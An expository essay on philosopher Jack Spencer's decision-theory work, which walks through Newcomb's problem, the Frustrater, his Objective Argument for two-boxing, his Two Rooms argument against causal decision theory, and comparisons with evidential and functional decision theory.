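# Jack Spencer on Newcomb's problem and rational pluralism

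## Jack Spencer and the two decision problems behind his work

Jack Spencer is a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy lists him as an associate professor under his full name, John Haven Spencer II. He works on metaphysics and on decision theory, which asks what an agent may rationally choose when she does not know how her choices will turn out. His earlier papers were about relativism, chance and ability. In *Able to Do the Impossible* (2016), for example, he argued that an agent can be able to do something metaphysically impossible. In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), Spencer and Ian Wells gave a new argument about an old puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Spencer set out his own theory, rational pluralism, in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, which he drafted in 2019 and published in 2020. *An argument against causal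 decision theory* followed in 2021. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists two more of his decision-theory papers, one against evidential decision theory (2020) and one against a newer approach called graded ratifiability (2023). In 2024 Spencer and Rhys Borchert, of the University of Arizona, published *Newcomb, Frustrated*, which criticizes Spencer's own theory, among others.

Most of this work is about two imaginary decisions, the famous Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater, which comes from the paper with Wells. Spencer has a firm view about what to do in each, but neither of the two leading theories of rational choice matches his view on both.

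### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor predicted her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the prediction was that she would take both. The agent knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

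| | Predictor expected only the opaque box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is the claim that reason requires her to take both boxes, and one-boxing is the claim that it requires her to take only the opaque one. Both claims are appealing. People who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. But each column of the table shows that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did yesterday.

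The physicist William Newcomb came up with the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. Almost all the friends and students Nozick had tried it on found the answer obvious, but they split nearly evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly. Professional philosophers are not much closer to agreement. Spencer's review of *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), an essay collection edited by Arif Ahmed, cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which only about 55% of respondents took a side. Of those, about 60% favoured both boxes and 40% favoured one.

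Newcomb's problem can have the same structure without a predictor. It requires only an option that is worse in itself but correlated with a good state of affairs that it doesn't help cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. The two players are isolated, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But they think so much alike that one player's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too.

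### Two ways to average

Spencer describes a decision with four ingredients, ⟨C, u, A, K⟩:

- C is the agent's credence function. A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, and C assigns one to every proposition.
- u is her utility function, which measures how desirable she finds each way the world might be.
- A is the set of her options, the things she can choose in this decision. No two of them can be chosen together.
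- K is the set of dependency hypotheses. Each one is a full statement of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her choice.

The notion of a dependency hypothesis comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Only two matter in Newcomb's problem: that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 whatever the agent does, and that it is empty whatever she does. Spencer assumes for now that the agent is ideal, with unlimited powers of introspection and deduction, so she always knows her own credences and calculates correctly.

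An option a and a dependency hypothesis k together settle everything the agent cares about, so their conjunction, ak, has a single utility, u(ak). The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if she chose it, which is u(ak) for whichever k is true. Treat dollars as units of value, and suppose that the opaque box is empty. Then the actual value of taking it alone is 0, and the actual value of taking both boxes is 1,000.

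The agent cannot see into the box, though, so she does not know which k is true. She has to average over the possibilities, and there are two ways of doing it. In Spencer's notation, with both sums running over every k in K:

V(a) = Σ C(k | a) u(ak)

U(a) = Σ C(k) u(ak)

The V-value, or evidential expected value, of an option a weights each possible payoff by the agent's credence in k on the supposition that she chooses a. The U-value, or causal expected value, uses her unconditional credence in k instead. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent always maximizes V-value, while according to causal decision theory (CDT), she always maximizes U-value. The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used V for how welcome an option is as news and U for how well it serves the agent's goals.

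For most everyday choices, the two averages support the same option. They can support different options when an option is evidence for something it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first result does not cause the second. A connection of this kind can raise an option's V-value but not its U-value.

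(A note on notation, for anyone who goes on to the papers. Spencer and Wells speak of "e-expected value" and "c-expected value", and define the causal one with credences about what would happen if the agent chose each option. Spencer's later papers put V(ak) where the formulas above have u(ak). None of this affects the two problems here.)

Now for the numbers. On the supposition that she takes only the opaque box, the agent is nearly certain that it holds $1,000,000. On the supposition that she takes both, she is nearly certain that it is empty. So, rounding those credences to 1 and 0:

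V(only the opaque box) ≈ (1)(1,000,000) + (0)(0) = 1,000,000

V(both boxes) ≈ (0)(1,001,000) + (1)(1,000) = 1,000

According to EDT, she should therefore leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for this to hold. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever option she takes, one-boxing has a V-value of 1,000,000r and two-boxing has a V-value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r), so one-boxing has the higher V-value when r exceeds 0.5005.

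For U-value, let p be her present credence that the opaque box holds $1,000,000. She uses the same p for both options, because she knows that her choice has no influence on the contents:

U(only the opaque box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The difference is exactly 1,000 and does not depend on p. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes whether the agent is almost sure the box is full or almost sure it is empty. Spencer and Wells note that a few philosophers dispute what the two theories recommend. Ellery Eells argued that EDT really favours taking both boxes, and Wolfgang Spohn argued that CDT really favours taking one. Spencer follows the usual reading, on which EDT favours one box and CDT favours both. He is convinced that the agent should take both boxes, so he rejects EDT. His argument for two-boxing does not rest on the U-values, since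 nobody who favours one box would accept them as decisive.

### The Frustrater

In the second problem, the agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her distributed the $100 yesterday. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, the predictor put all the money in the other. If the predictor expected her to take the envelope, the predictor put $50 in each box. Again, she knows all of this.

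| | A holds $100 (predictor expected B) | B holds $100 (predictor expected A) | Each holds $50 (predictor expected the envelope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take B | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells based the case on earlier ones, especially Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014). They added the condition that the agent cannot usefully randomize, either because she is unable to or because the predictor is good at catching people who do and punishes them severely. Without this condition, she could pick a box by a coin toss that the predictor could not foresee. She would then expect $50, and the envelope would look like a poor choice.

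Start with the U-values. The three columns of the table are the dependency hypotheses that matter; call them kA, kB and kE, in order. The envelope pays $40 in every column, so its U-value is 40. For the boxes:

U(A) = 100 C(kA) + 0 C(kB) + 50 C(kE)

U(B) = 0 C(kA) + 100 C(kB) + 50 C(kE)

When the two lines are added, every credence is multiplied by 100. The three credences sum to 1, so U(A) + U(B) = 100, whatever the agent believes. At least one box therefore has a U-value of 50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's, so CDT never permits taking the envelope. Which box has the higher U-value depends on her credences.

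The V-values are very different because, on the supposition that she takes A, the agent is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw this and that A is empty, and the same goes for B. With an almost perfect predictor, V(A) and V(B) are both about 0, while V(envelope) is 40. The envelope can still have the highest V-value if the predictor is much less accurate. If r is the chance that the predictor expected her to take a certain box, given that she takes it, then the V-value of that box is at most 100(1 − r), which is below 40 whenever r is above 0.6. EDT recommends the envelope, and most people's first reaction is probably to take it too. People who take the envelope always get $40, while those who take a box almost always get nothing.

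Spencer and Wells suggest a real-life case like this, in which a commuter can go home by either of two highways or by ferry. The ferry is always second-fastest. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which changes from day to day. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway this commuter takes, the other is probably the faster one. I do not think the case as they describe it matches exactly, or at least the arithmetic does not carry over.

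Say the ferry takes 40 minutes, the quick highway 35 and the slow one 90. A commuter who is evenly split between the highways expects either to take 62.5 minutes, so CDT recommends the ferry as well. For a true Frustrater, the quick highway must save more time compared with the ferry than the slow one loses.

The Frustrater is also the standard example of what Spencer calls an unstable decision. If an agent's credences in kA, kB and kE are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then U(A) is 60 and U(B) is 40, so A maximizes U-value. But on the supposition that she takes A, she is nearly certain that the predictor expected A and put the $100 in B, so the U-value of A falls to about 0 and that of B rises to about 100. On the supposition that she takes B, the U-value of A is about 100 and that of B is about 0. Taking the envelope is also unstable, because on the supposition that she takes it, she is nearly certain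 that each box holds $50, which is more than the $40 in the envelope.

Spencer calls a decision stable if some option maximizes U-value both on the agent's current credences and on the credences she has on the supposition that she chooses that option. A decision is unstable if no option does. Newcomb's problem is stable because taking both boxes has a U-value 1,000 higher than taking one box, whatever the agent's credences.

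The definition makes sense only if an agent can have credences about her own options while she is still deciding. Some philosophers deny this because they think deliberating about a choice prevents an agent from predicting it. Spencer and Wells side with those who think an agent can do both.

Spencer holds that reason requires taking the envelope in the Frustrater and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Many decision theorists would give up one of these verdicts to keep their theory. Ahmed defends EDT and accepts that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take only the opaque box, while James Joyce defends CDT and resists the intuition about the envelope. Borchert and Spencer point out that neither theory will satisfy someone who shares both of Spencer's intuitions, because EDT agrees only with the one about the envelope and CDT only with the one about Newcomb's problem.

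## The argument for taking both boxes

People who take both boxes usually argue that doing so pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells agree that one should take both boxes, but they argue that the principle behind this reasoning is false and offer a different argument for the choice.

### Causal dominance and the Semi-Frustrater

The crudest version of the principle, which nobody accepts, forbids choosing an option if some other option is better in every possible state of the world. Suppose an extortionist offers to leave a moviegoer's windshield alone for $10 and credibly threatens to smash it otherwise. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she is $10 better off if she has not paid. But the extortionist will break it if she refuses, and a new one costs $1,000, so she should obviously pay.

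The usual repair is to count only states that the agent knows she cannot influence. One option causally dominates another if it is better in every such state. The agent in Newcomb's problem cannot influence what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes causally dominates taking one. If it is never rational to choose a causally dominated option, she should take both. Game theory textbooks and many decision theorists treat this premise as beyond dispute. CDT also implies it, because an option that pays more under every dependency hypothesis has the higher U-value whatever the agent's credences.

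Spencer and Wells reject the premise because of a case they call the Semi-Frustrater. The agent can press a white button or a black button, with either hand, and she gets whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor forecast which button she would press and put the $100 in the box of the other colour. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor scanned only half of her brain, and its forecasts are 90% reliable if she uses her right hand and only 50% reliable if she uses her left. The agent knows all of this.

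| | White box holds $100 | Black box holds $100 |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Whichever button she presses, the right hand pays $5 more than the left. The V-values point the other way:

V(either button, right hand) = (0.9)(5) + (0.1)(105) = 15

V(either button, left hand) = (0.5)(0) + (0.5)(100) = 50

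Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to use her left hand and may press either button. They think this is clear from the case itself, and do not rest it on the V-values because they reject EDT. If they are right, it is sometimes rational to choose a causally dominated option, and the usual argument for two-boxing fails.

One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, just as left-handers end up richer than right-handers. A one-boxer can therefore ask why the left-handers' wealth should support the intuition about the left hand if the one-boxers' wealth is no reason to take one box. Spencer and Wells have two answers. The first concerns how much money is available to each group, and is discussed with the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection below. The second, which they consider more important, concerns what the agent can know about her own choice.

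### Stable access

The option that is in fact best for an agent can differ from the one it makes sense for her to choose. In a case called Boxes like Miners, an agent chooses one of three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle box holds $9, and that one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other nothing, but she does not know which. The $10 is in the right-hand box. Taking that box maximizes actual value, so it is the only objectively permissible option. But it would be foolish to risk $9 for a chance at one more dollar, so the only rationally permissible option is the middle box.

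According to Spencer and Wells, the rational "ought" can always guide the agent, while the objective "ought" sometimes cannot. On the orthodox view, a quantity can guide choices only if it depends on nothing but the agent's beliefs and desires. U-value and V-value meet this condition, and actual value never does. Spencer and Wells think that whether a quantity can guide an agent varies from one occasion to the next. If the boxes were transparent, actual value could guide the agent. U-value, in turn, cannot guide a firefighter who has calculated the U-values of entering by each of three doors but has lost her notes and has no time to redo the calculations, even though it depends only on her own beliefs and desires.

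Their own test is stable access. An agent has access to a quantity if she is in a position to know that a particular option maximizes it. Her access is stable if she would still be in a position to know this, supposing that she chooses that option.

A variant called Unstable Boxes like Miners is meant to show why access alone is not enough. There are four boxes in a row. The middle two are transparent and hold $9 each. The outer two are opaque, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. The $10 is on the far right if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take either box on the left, and on the far left if the predictor expected her to take either box on the right. The agent believes that she will take the middle-left box, so she believes that the $10 is on the far right. Suppose that it is, and that the predictor is good enough for her belief to count as knowledge.

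She then knows which option has the highest actual value. But supposing she takes the far-right box, the predictor probably expected this and the $10 is probably on the far left. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take one of the $9 boxes, even though she knows where the $10 is.

This verdict is surprising, and a defender of CDT could resist it, since the far-right box has a U-value close to 10 when she chooses. Spencer and Wells reply that to be guided by a quantity, you must be able to know both what you will choose and that your choice maximizes that quantity. Without stable access, you are either surprised by your own choice or expect to choose an option that isn't the best.

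### The Objective Argument

Spencer and Wells can now replace the premise about dominance with one about knowledge. They call the result the Objective Argument:

1. If an agent has stable access to actual value, reason requires her to maximize it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has stable access to actual value, and only taking both boxes maximizes it.
3. So reason requires her to take both boxes.

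The agent does not know the actual value of taking both boxes, which could be 1,000 or 1,001,000, but she knows that it is 1,000 higher than the actual value of taking only the opaque box. If she supposes that she takes both, she becomes nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, but the difference is still 1,000, so her access is stable.

In the Semi-Frustrater, by contrast, she cannot settle on an option and still think it is the best one. If she supposes that she will press white with her right hand, she becomes 90% confident that the $100 is in the black box. If she supposes that she will press white with her left hand, she still knows that the right hand would pay more. Because she has no stable access to actual value, the first premise does not apply, so the case does not refute the new argument as it does the old one.

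Causal dominance still matters here because it is how the agent knows that two-boxing has the higher actual value. If one option causally dominates all the others, an ideal agent always has stable access to actual value. No option dominates all the others in the Semi-Frustrater, where each right-handed press dominates only the left-handed press of the same button.

One may still wonder why knowing which option is best should settle what to do if knowing that one option is better than another is irrelevant. The agent who presses white with her left hand knows that she is giving up $5. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed claimed that the best case for two-boxing relies on a principle that forbids such choices, in which an agent knowingly does worse than she would have done on some identifiable alternative. Spencer and Wells say that they don't need so strong a principle, and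 that a ranking by actual value affects what the agent rationally ought to do only if she has stable access to it. This probably won't persuade someone who finds causal dominance obvious, but she can still accept the Objective Argument.

The argument also does not need any credence about what is in the opaque box. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, points out that the agent might know exactly how reliable the predictor is and still have no good basis for saying how likely the box is to be full. If so, there are no U-values to compare and CDT by itself recommends nothing in Newcomb's problem, but the agent would still know that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

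### Another standard of objective value

The first premise reflects a more general idea, that the rational "ought" should not contradict the objective "ought" when the objective "ought" can guide an agent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates how strange a contradiction would be in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, a blog post inspired by Spencer and Wells. He imagines a Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are amounts of moral value and the agent cares about nothing else. She knows that she objectively ought to take both boxes, but according to EDT it would be irrational for her to do so. Schwarz finds this result unappealing, but grants that it is not a logical contradiction.

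One-boxers could accept the general idea but deny that actual value is the right objective standard. Ahmed suggested this to Spencer and Wells, and proposed a quantity called e-actual value instead. Both quantities are V-values for a better-informed agent. For actual value, she learns everything relevant that her choice does not causally influence. For e-actual value, she learns only the things that her choice is not evidence about, meaning those with the same credence on the supposition of any option. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so she does not learn them. Taking only that box still has a value of about 1,000,000, so it is objectively best by this standard.

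Spencer and Wells reply with two cases. In the first, box A in the Frustrater holds $100. It seems clear that A is then objectively the best choice, but e-actual value favours the $40 envelope, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the boxes. In the second, the agent in Boxes like Miners thinks her intuition is slightly good, so she is a little more confident that the left box holds the $10 on the supposition that she takes it. Her choice is then evidence about the outer boxes, and e-actual value favours the $9 box even though the $10 is in the right box. A one-boxer could accept both results, but this "objective" standard would then depend partly on how the agent sees herself, which is odd for a standard that is supposed to depend on the facts.

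Ahmed and Spencer later argued together, in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable* (2019), that no other standard would help EDT. They start from the principle that, if options have objective values, an agent may always rationally choose an option when she is certain that it has the highest one. (Certainty avoids the problem in Unstable Boxes like Miners, because an agent who is certain of a claim remains certain of it on the supposition that she takes any option to which she gives nonzero credence.) They argue that EDT violates this principle, and so is incompatible with options having objective values at all.

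The paper considers three arguments. The argument from Newcomb's problem itself fails, and the only one that succeeds is that objective value is always "Newcombizable". Roughly, this means that whatever objective value is, there could be a decision like Newcomb's problem in which EDT forbids the option that the agent is certain has the most objective value.

The co-authors disagree about how to respond to this result. One is inclined to give up objective values and the other to give up EDT, and their other work strongly suggests who holds which view. Spencer and Wells had said that giving up objective values would abandon an assumption that both sides share. But giving them up lets one-boxers resist the argument, and Spencer left the matter open, writing in his review of Ahmed's collection that it "remains to be seen" whether a causal conception of actual value is defensible.

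### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known objection to two-boxing is that two-boxers end up poorer. If the predictor is 90% reliable, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that these averages are just V-values, so using them as the standard of rationality would be circular. He thinks the objection works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose more wisely.

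To show what is wrong with this, Wells describes a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer only because of the observer's policy, and wastes $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from a brain scan, for example, one-boxers tend to have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

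Spencer and Wells also make the same point in terms of rooms. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room with more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers in a room with $1,000. Comparing rooms is also their other answer to the worry about the Semi-Frustrater. Left-handers and right-handers all choose in rooms with exactly $105, so richer rooms cannot explain why left-handers do better.

Ahmed replies that one-boxers and two-boxers do have equal opportunities in the sense that matters. As Spencer reports it, an agent has an "E-opportunity" for something if her confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. By this measure, everyone who faces Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities, and one-boxers make better use of them. Spencer objects that you could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking that hard work would make them rich. This is a strong objection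 to the definition, but it does not show that only causal opportunities matter.

Wells also tries to turn the objection against EDT. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Obviously, she should take it for free. A predictor has guessed whether she will pay and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expected her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to pay. Otherwise, another coin toss determines whether the light is on.

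The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. If she follows EDT and looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees. With a perfect predictor, the V-values are:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | about 2,667 |
| Light off | about −3,667 | −4,000 |

She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a follower of CDT keeps the $2,000, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. Everyone gets the same fair coin, so Wells thinks the difference in wealth in this case reflects the quality of the choices.

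Defenders of EDT can reply that the agent loses only because she cannot bind herself to take the box for free after looking. Wells answers that followers of CDT cannot bind themselves either, and they still do better. But it is not clear how much these comparisons prove. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives his own case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but he also notes that for almost any two theories, each does better on average in some cases.

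Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, draws a different lesson from the objection. EDT's success does not carry over to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of EDT would take both boxes if they saw $1,000,000 in the second, so the predictor will usually have left it empty. Greene suggests comparing whole decision theories by their results instead of comparing single acts.

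### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) does well on Greene's test. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function, wherever someone computes or models it, would have the best results. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate model of the agent in the predictor's mind produces the same decision as the agent.

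If the predictor is 99% reliable, the values in Newcomb's problem are:

FDT value of one box = (0.99)(1,000,000) + (0.01)(0) = 990,000

FDT value of both boxes = (0.01)(1,001,000) + (0.99)(1,000) = 11,000

FDT therefore recommends taking one box. Its numbers match EDT's, but unlike EDT it ignores correlations that do not run through the decision procedure. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a predictor who relies only on eye colour, and say that an FDT agent who knew this would take both boxes. They would therefore agree with Wells about Bluecomb but disagree that Newcomb's problem is like it, at least if the predictor's brain scan tracks how the agent decides and not just a trait that one-boxers happen to share.

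Spencer does not argue against FDT in his main papers on decision theory. Borchert and Spencer cite Levinstein and Soares only in a note, about a different problem for EDT. A comparison of FDT with the Objective Argument therefore applies FDT to the argument rather than reporting an actual exchange.

In the Frustrater, if the agent's procedure selects box A, a predictor who models it accurately expects this and leaves A empty. The same goes for B. Each box is therefore worth about $0 and the envelope is worth $40, so FDT recommends the envelope. Levinstein and Soares reach a similar verdict about a case of their own, in which Death has predicted where the agent will go. She can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. In either city, meeting Death is worth 0 to her and escaping is worth 1,000. On Olympus, meeting Death is worth 500 and escaping is worth −1. Both cities causally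 dominate Olympus, but FDT recommends the climb. So, like Spencer and Wells, they think it can be rational to choose a causally dominated option.

The disagreement over the Objective Argument is about what would happen if the agent chose differently. Spencer and Wells hold the contents of the boxes fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is like imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. In their view, if the agent took both boxes, the opaque box would probably be empty, and if she took one, it would probably be full.

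A defender of FDT could therefore accept the first premise and deny the second, arguing that one-boxing leads to the better outcome. If "actual value" is defined causally, as Spencer and Wells define it, the second premise is true and she has to deny the first.

Her standard of objective value would do better than Ahmed's in one of the two test cases. In Boxes like Miners, nobody has modelled the agent, so her faith in her own intuition makes no difference and the box with $10 is objectively best. But in the Frustrater, she would still have to say that the envelope is objectively better than a box that holds $100.

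The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is harder for her. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see $1,000,000 in the other box. The agent knows the actual value of each option, and her choice cannot change what she sees, so the first premise of the Objective Argument is most plausible here. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

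Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a story about a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue her only if she will pay him $1,000 once she is in town. By then, paying gains her nothing, but people who would not pay never reach town. Many people think she should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box is the same choice.

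They also admit that FDT has a problem that CDT does not. Logic determines a function's output, so an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if a logical truth were false, and there is no satisfactory theory for answering such questions.

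## Why Spencer rejects causal decision theory and some of its replacements

Spencer agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem but not about the Frustrater, where he would take the $40 envelope and CDT never permits it. Most defenders of CDT distrust his intuition about the envelope or don't share it. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer worries that arguing over such cases leads only to a clash of intuitions. He therefore tries to refute CDT with a general principle about preferences that its defenders would find hard to reject.

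### The Guaranteed Principle

The principle is about which decisions an agent would rather face. A decision guarantees $n if there is a particular option that she knows would pay $n. It forces $n if she knows that every option would pay $n. The Frustrater guarantees $40, because she can always take the envelope, but it doesn't force any amount.

According to the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision with an option that guarantees some amount to a decision whose only option gives her less. Spencer derives this from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. Suppose her only option is an envelope with $40 in it. If someone adds two boxes that she may take instead, she should like the new decision at least as much, since she can still take the envelope. She also prefers being forced to take $40 to being forced to take $35, so she should prefer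 the decision with the boxes to one where she must take $35.

The principle applies only to perfectly rational agents who expect to remain so. Someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick the worst option whenever she has a choice would be wise to avoid choices. Spencer also assumes that the agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and knows that her desires won't change and that she won't lose information. He concedes that one-boxers might object to the principle because it resembles causal dominance. But he is arguing here against CDT, whose defenders accept causal reasoning.

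### Two Rooms

In Spencer's test case, Two Rooms, an agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater, who predicted yesterday what she would take if she went in. She knows all of this and knows that she always follows CDT, so she is certain that in Room 2 she would take box A or box B, and not the envelope.

Room 1 has a U-value of 35. For Room 2, she has to consider what she would get under each of the three dependency hypotheses: that A holds the $100 (kA), that B holds it (kB), and that each box holds $50 (kE). If A holds the $100, for instance, she gets it only if A is the box she takes. So:

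U(Room 2) = 100 C(kA) C(A | Room 2 and kA) + 100 C(kB) C(B | Room 2 and kB) + 50 C(kE)

If she thinks the predictor is almost perfect, she is nearly certain that one box holds all the money and that she would take the other one. Every term is then close to 0, and so is the U-value of Room 2. The predictor doesn't have to be this good. Suppose that her credences in kA, kB and kE are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that if one box holds all the money, she thinks she has a 0.2 chance of taking it. Then:

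U(Room 2) = (0.4)(20) + (0.4)(20) + (0.2)(50) = 26

In both versions she takes the $35, although Room 2 guaranteed $40. If CDT were true, a perfectly rational agent would knowingly follow it, so she would violate the Guaranteed Principle. Spencer concludes that CDT is false.

Spencer thinks her mistake is her disposition to take a box in Room 2, not her choice of Room 1. Given that disposition, taking the $35 is a sensible way to protect herself. A rational agent would expect to take the envelope, so she would value Room 2 at $40 and go in.

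A defender of CDT could reply that having more options is sometimes bad for a rational agent. In game theory, a player can gain by giving up an option, for example by making a threat she cannot take back. But this helps her because it changes what the other player does. In Two Rooms, the predictor has already acted, and the agent who pays to avoid the extra options is protecting herself only from her own later choice. The reply is hard to accept if that later choice is supposed to be perfectly rational.

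### Can causal decision theory avoid the result?

Two Rooms is odd because the agent would change her valuation as soon as she walked in. Inside Room 2, at least one of the boxes has a U-value of 50 or more. But from the doorway, she treats her later choice as something to predict, and predicts that she will take an empty box.

One remedy is to let her choose a whole course of action at the door, such as entering Room 2 and taking A. The U-values of the two courses that end with a box sum to 100, so at least one beats the $35, and CDT would recommend entering Room 2. Spencer replies that she has no such option, because at the door she can decide only which room to enter, and what she does inside is a later decision.

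Gerard Rothfus proposed a related remedy in *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Rothfus traces the violation to the fact that causal decision theorists usually value present and future acts differently, and offers a version of CDT that values them in the same way. This version respects the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, but Rothfus also shows that valuing present and future acts in the same way is not enough to make CDT respect the principle in general.

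Even in Two Rooms, the remedy may leave the agent worse off than CDT would. If she goes into Room 2 and still takes a box, she will usually leave with nothing, whereas the ordinary follower of CDT leaves with $35.

Another way to try to avoid the argument, which an editor suggested to Spencer, is to calculate U-value by a different method, called imaging. To evaluate an option, the agent shifts her credence from each possibility in which she does something else to similar possibilities in which she chooses that option. Suppose that she splits the shifted credence equally between taking A and taking B, whatever she expects to do. The U-value of Room 2 is then higher the less she expects to enter it. With a perfect predictor, it is 50(1 − q), where q is her credence that she will go in. But this equals 35 when q is 0.3, so she could still be indifferent between the rooms, even though the Guaranteed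 Principle requires her to prefer Room 2.

### Sure losses

A seemingly simpler argument is that CDT must be wrong because it costs its followers money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue this way in *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*. They describe a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices that together lose money for certain. In Two Rooms, too, the agent ends up with $35 when she could have made sure of $40 by going into Room 2 and taking the envelope.

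Spencer thinks that perfectly rational agents can be exploitable, so he doesn't use this argument. His example is Ahmed's Insurance, a variation on one of Ahmed's cases. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if the predictor expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. She can stake $75 to win $25 if it was right, or stake $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

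| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet on "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet on "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet on "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

She could guarantee herself $25 by taking only the opaque box and betting on "wrong". But the predictor is much more than 75% reliable, so on any sensible theory she should bet on "right" when the time comes. She can foresee that she will do so, which makes the U-value of taking both boxes −15. If she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely, the U-value of taking only the opaque box is (0.5)(75) + (0.5)(−125) = −25. So she takes both boxes, bets on "right" and is certain to lose $15.

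Spencer thinks neither step is irrational. Following Ahmed, he treats the case as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves. In the table below, the predictor is 90% reliable. Each cell gives the U-value for the earlier self and then for the later self, who knows which boxes she took.

| | Later self bets on "right" | Later self bets on "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes only the opaque box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
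| Earlier self takes both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The two selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self does better by betting on "right", whatever the other does. Each self chooses rationally, but they end up with −15 each when they could have had 25 each.

The two selves disagree because taking the boxes changes what the agent believes. Schwarz makes a similar point about a variant called Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, in which the best plan according to CDT is best only while the agent believes she won't carry it out. Here, taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" is worth 35 in advance, but −45 once she has taken both boxes.

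This excuse does not work in Two Rooms. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, both of her selves assign 50 to entering Room 2 and taking either box, 40 to entering it and taking the envelope, and 35 to entering Room 1. No conflict between them could explain why she takes the $35.

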